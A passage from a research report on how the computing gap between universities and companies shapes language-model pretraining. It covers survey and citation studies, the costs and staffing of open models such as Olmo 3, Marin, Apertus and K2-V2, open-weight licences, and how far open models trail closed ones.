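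The gap between universities is also widening. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that across 57 American computing departments that award PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the most recent year reported, while it hardly changed at the 10th and 25th percentiles. Shared national machines could make up some of the difference, but researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on them between 2014 and 2023. A professor at a liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer graphics cards.

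### Who builds the large models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing for their time, the share built by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers built about 81% of such models.

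The change was sharpest for models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do. Of the 23 models with over a billion weights released in 2022, companies working alone produced 16 and universities working alone produced one. The largest model of this kind from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Although the team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the training run took less than 1% of the computing used for the largest industry model.

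More recent figures are even more skewed towards industry. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists for 2025, 87 came from industry (91.6%), five from collaborations between industry and universities, and one from academia. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. A small model for a language such as Tamil would be unlikely to make the list, so the figures show who builds prominent models but not who else can pretrain one.

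Besiroglu and colleagues give some evidence that computing pushed universities out. In 25 subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.8%. At the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, teams with an industry member reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. But companies may enter a subfield because it has become commercially useful, and then bring both the large experiments and the extra authors. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that academics often look for new ideas while companies look for improvements to a product, so some academics wouldn't build a large language model even if they could.

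Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, against 11.5% from industry, according to Stanford HAI. They also wrote most of that year's 100 most-cited papers, while industry's share fell from 19 papers in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may have been publishing less of their best work, which would make universities look stronger than they are. Still, if a lack of computing were crippling academic AI research as a whole, we would expect some sign of it in these figures.

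### What researchers say limits them

The most direct evidence against computing as the main barrier comes from a survey of AI researchers in the United States, reported in *Resource Democratization* (2024). Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran the survey in the spring and summer of 2022. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished worked in academia and most of the rest in industry.

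The respondents considered skilled people more important than computing. In their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would hire researchers or engineers first, and about a fifth would start with computing. They had also turned down and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing.

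Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive project. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the academics may have used slower chips, in which case they would have done less computing in the same number of hours. More academics than industry researchers said that their need for computing had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried about the next ten years.

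This is good evidence about AI research as a whole in mid-2022, but much weaker evidence about pretraining. The survey closed months before ChatGPT appeared, and the respondents included people in robotics, computer vision and many other areas where a project may never need a large model. Respondents who already used more computing were more worried about it, and the academics who used the most were the most worried of all. In their conclusion, Gelles and colleagues accept that computing constrains progress on foundation models, but argue that this affects a small minority of AI researchers. That minority is the relevant group for questions about pretraining, and it has presumably grown since. Foundation-model papers rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024 at the conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, although most of those papers used an existing model.

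### Whether more chips bring more success

Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry papers in the number of GPUs or in their combined speed. One reason may be that they assigned each paper to the institution of its senior author, so a paper by a professor whose student ran the experiments at Google would count as academic. They also found that industry dominated the very top of the range. Typical academic and industry papers can use similar computing power even if only companies can run the largest experiments.

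Chen and colleagues did find that papers in their sample with an industry author reported more powerful hardware than those without one, even among papers from the same year, conference and topic. Their result is probably the better guide for language research, because comparing papers on the same topic removes some of the differences in what the two groups study.

The study's main question was whether papers that use more powerful hardware have more influence. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of all reported computing capability, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, hardware ten times as powerful was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Including hardware in the prediction of that rank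 explained less than an additional 0.5% of the total variation.

The association looks larger when measured in other ways. Hardware ten times as powerful was associated with 61% more raw citations. Papers in the top fifth for hardware had a 14.5% chance of being among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% for the others. So a few papers with powerful hardware may gain a great deal even though the usual advantage is small. As Chen and colleagues say, none of this shows cause and effect. They also measured the largest set of chips each paper mentioned, not how long it was used, so eight GPUs used for an afternoon count the same as eight used for three months.

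### Research that nobody attempted

Studies of published papers have a more basic weakness, because they miss projects that were never started for lack of GPUs. Suppose 100 university groups have four GPUs each, and 20 of them would most like to compare ways of pretraining. Those 20 calculate that the runs would take years, so they study how to prompt existing models instead. All 100 groups publish papers that needed no more than four GPUs, and some are cited often. Someone looking for a link between GPUs and citations would find none, even though 20 groups had changed topic because they had too few GPUs.

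Neither Hao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues could detect this, because both started from papers that exist. Hao and colleagues also looked at 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, and found that their hardware was only slightly less powerful. But those papers also came from researchers who had been able to run their experiments. The small effect on citations was therefore measured only among people who had enough computing for the project they chose.

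Gelles and colleagues came closer by asking about projects that respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned in the previous two years. Of the respondents, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of computing, so most had done so at least once, and 76% had revised projects for that reason at least sometimes. But researchers can only report projects they seriously considered. People who gave up on pretraining years ago, or chose another specialty as students, would truthfully say that computing rarely stops them. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes of such projects. The restriction may therefore do an individual very little harm even if it leaves a subject understudied.

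Khandelwal and colleagues say that academic groups "often opt out" of controlled pretraining experiments, but did not count how often. Two-thirds of their respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. What people say they would do with free hardware is weak evidence, but it suggests some unmet demand.

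Khandelwal and colleagues also give an example of how missing experiments can misdirect research. CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text, performed very well in 2021, and researchers initially attributed this to its training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own caption. In 2023, a team ran more controlled comparisons and found that the objective explained less of the performance than researchers had thought. Khandelwal's group argues that the field spent the intervening years building on one approach when it should have been testing others. This is only one example, and they can't show that academics with more chips would have run the comparison sooner.

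A better test would give large computing allocations to randomly chosen applicants and compare what they went on to study with what the other applicants studied. None of these studies did that. Without such a test, the share of large models that universities build is probably the best available sign of the missing research, but that share reflects many things besides computing.

### Staff, skill and time

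A group with enough chips for a large training run must still divide the model and data among them, and it needs engineers to step in when hardware fails. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running such a cluster takes dedicated staff, while individual students or small teams do most PhD research. About $150 million of the $500 million gift that founded the Kempner Institute is for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries.

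Timings by Khandelwal and colleagues show how much skill can speed up training. With default settings, Pythia-1B would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. Across the Pythia models, the best combination of settings was on average 4.3 times as fast as the defaults, and it made some runs possible that had exceeded the chips' memory. To save memory, the chips can divide the weights, and the extra numbers that training stores for each weight, among themselves instead of each keeping a full copy. They can also recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them. A group that doesn't know these methods could easily conclude that it needs four times as many chips as it does.

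Universities struggle to keep people with computing expertise. Shu and colleagues put the median stay of a junior system administrator at a major research university at 18 months, and cite a forecast that North America will be short of 2,500 to 3,000 specialists in high-performance computing by 2030. Cloud companies and national laboratories pay more. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* reports that when staff leave, their software often stops working, and suggests that universities hire research software engineers. Allen and Taufer say that professors are also held back by the time they spend competing for research funding and administering it, especially those with heavy teaching loads and little administrative support.

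A shortage of people and a shortage of computing make each other worse. In the survey by Gelles and colleagues, respondents who used the most computing were more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. A university without a cluster will struggle to recruit someone who knows how to run one, and without that person it will get less out of any chips it buys. Money would help with both shortages, which may be why respondents preferred grants to free computing when asked what the government should provide.

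Which of the two shortages matters more depends on the size of the model. For a model of about 1 billion weights, many departments already have enough chips, and skill and patience probably decide whether the work gets done. For Run A, a university needs a large cluster and must be willing to let one group use much of it. For Run B, skill cannot make up for the lack of chips. Even if Harvard's engineers kept 1,100 H100s running at full theoretical speed without interruption, which nobody achieves, the run would take nearly 15 years.

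## Groups outside the large companies that still pretrain

Since the start of 2025, at least four groups outside the large companies have trained a language model from scratch with more compute than Run A. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built Olmo 3. Marin began as a project at Stanford University and is now part of Open Athena, a non-profit. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. LLM360, which built K2-V2, is a project of the state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. All four publish their training data and code as well as their weights.

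The table applies the same cost formula as before to the main pretraining stage of these groups' models. It again assumes H100s at 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, whatever chips each group used.

| Model | Main backers | Weights (active) | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro 2.7B | Paul Allen's foundation, US government, Nvidia | 2.7 billion | 5.1 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 66,000 | $130,000 |
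| Marin Snowball | Open Athena | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 96,000 | $190,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Paul Allen's estate and foundation | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 850,000 | $1.7 million |
| Marin 535B | Open Athena, Huang Foundation | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| K2-V2 | Abu Dhabi | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 million | $8 million |
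| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 million | $10 million |
| Run B | xAI | undisclosed | undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 400 million | $800 million |

Run B is about 80 times as large as the Apertus run and about 470 times as large as the Olmo 3 run. Every run in the table except Run B would cost less than the $25 million that Harvard may spend on its second cluster.

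### How Ai2 built Olmo 3

Ai2, founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has about 200 staff. Its first OLMo model, released in early 2024, relied on other organisations' machines. *OLMo* (2024) acknowledges the chipmaker AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC, which gave the team access to the LUMI supercomputer, and Harvard's Kempner Institute. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 had 1,024 H100s set aside.

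*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the training timetable for the 32-billion-weight model. The first 9.5 days of pretraining used 512 chips, and the next 35 days used all 1,024. Mid-training and a stage that taught the model to handle long documents took about two and a half more days. Post-training for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length, took about nine days, bringing the total to about 56 days. A cluster of 1,024 chips provides 1.38 million GPU-hours in that time, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

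This figure covers the whole cluster for the whole period, including any idle chips. It leaves out the earlier experiments, which made up most of the project's 8.34 million GPU-hours. It also leaves out Olmo 3.1 Think, for which the team ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, worth about $226,000. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the same $2.75 million as the cost of Olmo 3.1, so its figure is slightly too low. The guide has no training hours or cost for Qwen3 or Falcon 3, so Ai2's accounting is unusually good even with these gaps.

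The run also lost computing time to ordinary faults. When everything worked, each chip processed 1,960 tokens per second, and at that speed 5.5 trillion tokens would take about 780,000 GPU-hours. The main pretraining stage took about 977,000, so roughly a fifth of the chip time went to crashes, restarts and other interruptions. In post-training, one round of preference tuning needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable, and the reinforcement learning lost at least one day in five. A less experienced team would presumably have lost more time to faults.

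On Ai2's own tests, Olmo 3.1 Think scored close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which had trained on about six times as many tokens. Olmo did better on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9), but worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (57.5 against 67.3), and on a programming test (83.3 against 90.2).

However, part of Olmo's ability came from Qwen. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025) that the team distilled the reasoning and instruction-following versions from leading open and closed models. For preference tuning, the team used answers from Qwen 3 32B as the good examples and answers from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights as the bad ones. The comparison of token counts therefore understates how much training text Olmo relied on, because it leaves out the text Alibaba used to train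 the Qwen models.

Because Ai2 had published everything, others could repeat the work. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (2026) describes how Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues at Google retrained the 7-billion-weight version from scratch, using different software and Google's own TPU chips. Their model matched the original on both training loss and held-out tests. This is about as strong as a check of a pretraining recipe can be, but it took the resources of one of the richest companies in the world.

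### Why Ai2's chief executive left

In March 2026 Ai2 told its staff that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. The main public explanation came from Bill Hilf, the board chair, who told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of charitable money.

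Later that month Farhadi joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which fits Hilf's account. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, also joined, as did Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's work on models that understand images, and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer. By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo effort. GeekWire named six more people, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, and the Olmo 3 report lists all six as core contributors.

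Ai2's funding was also changing. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with money for specific proposals, and that it was expected to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the fund's wider strategies were still in development. The claim about the fund's preferences rests on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Hilf's remarks. Both suggest that Ai2 could have afforded another Olmo 3, at about $17 million, but couldn't afford to try to catch up with the leading companies.

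### Whether large Olmo runs continue

Ai2 also has new money for computing. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded it $152 million over five years, including $77 million from Nvidia, to build open models for science. The whole award is about a fifth of the price of Run B. The first machines, which use Nvidia's B300 chips, came online in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Ai2 did not announce how many chips it had bought, and wrote that it puts effective use and sharing of the cluster ahead of "raw scale".

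There are good signs that Ai2 intends to train large models again. In May, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team who returned to lead its research, listed "scaled pretraining" among the plans. In June, an Ai2 employee disputed a suggestion that large Olmo runs were ending. In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) described new training software for mixture-of-experts models, which can reach a trillion weights or more, as a core system behind "the next generation of Olmo". An institute that planned only small models would have little reason to build that software.

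The departures and the lack, so far, of a finished model point the other way. Lambert left too, and wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that after Olmo 3 he never got another large post-training project started. In the week of 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a set of small language models, an agent for research, an agent for browsing the web, and a model that understands images and three-dimensional scenes, but no successor to the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3. Large-scale work on Olmo has probably slowed rather than stopped, but only a new large base model would confirm this.

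Ai2 used the same recipe to train five small language models, called Olmicro, which have 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and trained on 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a replacement for EleutherAI's Pythia models of 2023. Many studies of pretraining rely on Pythia, even though the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The largest Olmicro model scores 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as SmolLM3 3B (56.7), which trained on more than twice as many tokens. Ai2 released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints along with the data and code.

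A university department could repeat some of this work. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro took about a day on eight B300s. By the cost formula, that is about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or $1,100. Four A100s, a typical academic machine, could do it in under three weeks. The largest took a week on 128 B300s and would take about six years on the four A100s. A trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, so a department may be able to learn something about the larger sizes from the ones it can afford. Such predictions won't work for every ability, and 2.7 billion weights is still tiny next to the models people use.

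### A 535-billion-weight model from a team of ten

Marin's largest run shows that a small staff can take on a large model if someone donates the computing. Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in the year after it joined Open Athena, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). In August 2026 the team began to train a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active on each token. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Jen-Hsun Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia.

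Marin publishes its code, data, discussions and failed experiments while it works, and anyone could follow the model's loss during training. The team also publicly predicted how well the model would do on a standard set of texts at the end of pretraining, which it expected on 1 December. Pretraining finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

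The run used 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each rack holds 72 chips, but the supplier guarantees only 64 at a time (Wojdyla, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, 2026). That makes 704 chips for about 80 days, or roughly 1.35 million GPU-hours on chips more than twice as fast as an H100. Utilisation was 21.5%, compared with the 35% assumed in the table. The same work on H100s at 21.5% utilisation would cost about $6.5 million.

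One reason for the low utilisation is that mixture-of-experts models are hard to spread over many chips. The team first planned a model with 360 billion weights, the largest that would fit in a single rack if the chips gathered each layer's weights whenever they needed them. To train a larger model, the engineers left each expert on its own chip and sent the tokens to the experts instead. Huxiu reports that they had to write the code for this themselves because the software they used had no mature version for Nvidia's chips. The resulting model was about 50% larger and needed about the same computing per token, but 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts were dropped because the chosen expert was already full.

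Before the main run, the Marin team trained four smaller models, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion weights, to check that the loss fell as predicted. These took about 1% as much computing as the main run and revealed unstable training steps that the team could fix in time. The 1% isn't comparable to the figure for Olmo 3, where development took 82% of the GPU-hours, because it covers only the last set of tests and leaves out a year of earlier models, including one with 129 billion weights.

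One of those earlier models, Snowball, is the cheapest in the table after Olmicro. It has 67 billion weights, uses only 2 billion at a time and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training it took about a tenth of the computing used for Marin's previous model, which had 32 billion weights, and Snowball beat that model on the tests the team had published for it. Feuer (2026) estimates in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. On average, Snowball ranked slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight model, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

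Feuer's account suggests that post-training is now harder than pretraining for such a group. Good public data for reinforcement learning is scarce, and some companies get around this by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams. The Marin team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the released version came from a chain of 14. Researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena made substantial contributions for the first time, including two from the University of California, Berkeley and one from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

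Marin didn't collect most of its pretraining text either. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens, most of which came from "just a handful of open-source labs". The team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates, then trained just over 1,000 small models to work out how often to sample each kind of text. This is a lot of work, but much less than crawling and filtering the web from scratch. A team of ten probably could not have trained a model of this size if other groups had not released their data.

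### Apertus and K2-V2

The Swiss and Abu Dhabi models took more computing than any others in the table except Run B. The Apertus team trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, a public supercomputer, so the Swiss state paid for the machine and most of the people. LLM360 uploaded an improved version of the pretrained K2-V2 model on 22 January 2026.

More compute did not reliably produce a better model. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same tests on several base models, including the improved K2-V2, and the table gives each model's average score. Qwen 2.5 is a 2024 Alibaba model with open weights but undisclosed training data.

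| | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 39.7 | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| Programming | 39.7 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 48.3 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| General questions | 79.8 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 68.5 |

Apertus used about six times as much computing as Olmo 3 and scored lower in all four rows. K2-V2 used almost five times as much and was clearly ahead only in mathematics. Among these groups, the choice of data and methods seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of computing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus because its developers also wanted to cover more than 1,000 languages and respect website owners' objections to AI training, and these tests measure neither. Ai2 also chose the tests and used the main ones to guide its own decisions.

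Ai2 kept a few tests out of that process. On one of them, a set of mathematics problems from DeepMind, Olmo 3 scored 29.6, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 27B (30.4) and well below Qwen 2.5 (40.7). On a programming test it scored 21.8, close to Gemma (17.7) and far below Qwen (40.3). Overall, the best fully open base models in late 2025 were competitive with some companies' models of similar size, but still behind the best company model of that size from the year before in programming and science. They compared this well partly because Alibaba never released the 32-billion-weight base model of its next generation, Qwen 3. Lambert suspected that Alibaba held it back for competitive reasons.

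### Openness from a chipmaker

Nvidia publishes more about its Nemotron models than most companies do about theirs, including the weights, a detailed description of the training and much of the data. Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, has about 32 billion weights, uses about 3 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Although Nvidia treats it as the smallest model in its family, training it took roughly half as much computing as training Olmo 3 32B.

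Ai2 compared an earlier Nvidia model, Nemotron Nano 9B, with its own 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Nemotron led in programming by 43.1 to 30.7, while Olmo led in mathematics by 54.7 to 49.8. Ai2 lists Nemotron as open-weight rather than fully open because Nvidia does not release all of its data. The missing data may not matter to an outside group that wants to adapt the model or reuse the released data, but it would matter a great deal to someone checking whether a particular document was in the training data.

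Nvidia has a commercial reason for this openness, because it sells more chips when more organisations train and run their own models. Companies that sell access to their own models have the opposite incentive, so Nvidia's openness is more dependable than most. But Nvidia could still reverse its decision with its next model, as Alibaba did with the Qwen 3 base model. If that happened, the published Nemotron data would remain available. The Olmo team has already used some of Nvidia's post-training data to build its own.

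### A few patrons and a few dozen people

Besides developing Nemotron, Nvidia provides half of Ai2's largest award and made the chips for Olmo 3, Marin 535B and Apertus. Its chief executive's foundation donated the computing for Marin's largest run. There is no sign that Nvidia has used this position to influence what the groups study. But Ai2 and Marin, two of the leading American projects that build fully open models, would both be in difficulty if Nvidia and its chief executive lost interest.

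The other sources of money are just as concentrated. Paul Allen's fortune has paid for most of Ai2, and Apertus and K2-V2 are each backed by a single government. All of these patrons can easily afford a run of $2–10 million, but a commitment to keep paying for staff, experiments and the next model is harder to secure. Money for a specific use seems easier to find. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a tool for climate projections. That would pay for the final runs of Olmo 3 twice.

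It is harder to say how much these projects depend on particular people. Olmo 3 had more than 60 authors, and Lambert wrote that such team efforts are "incredibly hard to replicate" over a long period. He also thought that fully open post-training methods were about as far behind the companies' methods as they had ever been, and that the gap was growing. Within a few months, Ai2 lost many of its most experienced people to a company that could offer them far more computing power.

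Marin is evidence that a project can recover from losses like these. About a year after it had only one employee, its staff of ten trained a model with more than twice the compute used for Olmo 3 32B. They could use donated chips and other groups' published datasets and methods, so they needed far fewer people than if they had started from nothing. Ai2's own records should similarly help whoever trains the next Olmo. But records are less useful when a cluster fails mid-run, and several of the people who had handled such failures at Ai2 now work at Microsoft.

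## What companies' released models let others change

Few groups could pay for even the cheaper runs in the previous section, so most start from a model that a company has released. They can change its weights as much as their chips and its licence allow. The company decides which files to publish, on what terms, and whether to release a newer model.

### The parts of a release

A group with everything the developer had could return to any saved point in the original training run, change something and resume training from there. But companies that release open weights usually publish only the final weights, often the base model too, and little else from the run.

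| Missing part | What a group can't do | The usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run or train the model on its own machines | Retrieval, or whatever fine-tuning the company's service offers |
| Base model | Start from the model as it was before post-training | Train the finished assistant and repair the damage |
| Checkpoint from before the learning rate fell | Resume pretraining without re-warming | Re-warm and add replay |
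| Optimiser state | Resume a run exactly where it stopped | A short warm-up |
| Training data | Replay the original text, or retrain without part of it | Replay similar public text |
| Code and settings | Repeat the run | Other software, and experiments to find the settings |
| Permissive licence | Sell or share the result freely | Ask the developer, or choose another model |

Continuing to pretrain a finished assistant on raw web pages works against its post-training, because it pushes the model back towards continuing documents. A group that starts from the base model avoids this conflict. If the developer has published both versions, the group can also reuse the developer's post-training by adding the difference between their weights to its own model, as the Estonian team did. Alibaba did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B, so neither option is available for that model.

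Companies rarely publish a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell. DeepSeek could resume training from one to improve DeepSeek-V2's coding ability, but outsiders who wanted to do something similar had to start from the final weights and accept more forgetting.

To resume a run exactly, a group would also need the optimiser state. Many developers train with a method called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

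$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

The optimiser state is probably the part that a group would miss least if a company didn't release it. It holds two running averages for each weight, $m_t$ of the gradient and $v_t$ of the gradient squared. The training program moves each weight by roughly $\eta_t\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, so weights with habitually large gradients don't take much bigger steps than the rest. The second average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 20 steps if $\beta_2$ is 0.95 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. For a model with 7 billion weights, the weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the two averages add 56 gigabytes at four bytes each. A group without the averages starts both from zero, and its first steps can be erratic because they reflect only a few batches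 of text, but taking small steps at the start mostly solves this.

Missing data is a bigger problem, though how big depends on the goal. A group that wants to add something to a model can often use similar public text, as the Estonian team did. A group that wants to remove something, such as a set of medical pages it considers unreliable, can train the model to give different answers. But to produce the model that would have existed without those pages, it would need the rest of the data and a new pretraining run.

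### Licences

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. Meta's licences for Llama have more conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a Llama model came out needs Meta's permission to use it. Llama 2's licence also barred everyone from using the model's output to improve other companies' language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1, but requires the new model's name to begin with "Llama".

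Licence terms like these matter most to a group that wants to share its model. A university can study a model under almost any licence, but a hospital network that adapts one and shares it with other hospitals must also pass on the developer's conditions.

### Which models people build on

Researchers depended on company releases before ChatGPT. Google released BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers at the NeurIPS conference studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of that year's papers. They argue that a popular release can also steer research, because people study the model they have and build their tools around its design.

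Most of the adaptation projects described earlier started from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. A larger share of open-weight models now comes from China. In an issue brief, Stanford HAI describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world, and lists openness and performance among the main things developers consider when choosing a model. Scores that Epoch AI collected in spring 2026 help explain the shift. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of general ability, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8.

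### How far open-weight models trail

On the same index, the best open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and gave a gap of 3.4 months in June, measured by how long ago a closed model first reached the score of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60, so the 3.4-month figure understates what someone who wanted the best available model gave up by using an open one.

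Newer estimates cover narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months in cyber security (October 2026) and about 7 months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September 2026). Open-weight models may be weaker in those two areas than they are overall, so these estimates don't show that the general gap has grown.

All such estimates depend on benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to cross a threshold often got a lucky score, which may favour closed models if testers run more of them. A bias in favour of open models may be larger. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Even so, the best open models are good enough for a lot of paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan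 and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Staying a few months behind takes much less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2. Grok 4, the model behind Run B, came out six months earlier and scored 147.4, but its training used about 86 times as much computing. The two scores are too close to rank the models. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but no plausible error would eliminate such a large difference in computing.

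Kimi K2.5's training would cost about $9 million by the cost formula, slightly less than training Apertus, the Swiss model. A public institution could therefore afford a final run of this size. Matching Moonshot's methods, data and earlier experiments would be much harder, and Apertus's test scores suggest that these matter a great deal.

### When Meta changed course

Meta first restricted part of a release and later released a leading model without its weights. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its terms denied individuals and companies based in the European Union the rights to the versions that read images. They could still use the text-only versions. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through a service. Outsiders therefore could not download Meta's most capable model, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, above Kimi K2.6.

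Groups that built on Llama can still use their models, because Meta can't delete copies from other people's machines. The Estonian version of Llama 3.1 works as well as it did before, but its base dates from July 2024, and the team that made it can't apply its work to Muse Spark.

Moving to another developer's model requires a new training run. Weight differences from one model family can't be reused in another with a different design, and the best learning rate and replay mixture may change. The Estonian team could probably afford a new run, even if it had to repeat every experiment. Its collected text would still be useful, since its adapted Apertus did nearly as well as its adapted Llama.

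Losing one supplier is therefore a nuisance for this kind of project, as long as another company releases a comparable model. A group whose products or years of published experiments depend on one model would lose more.

### China's draft export controls

China is the largest source of strong open weights, and that supply now depends partly on its government. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control catalogue (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

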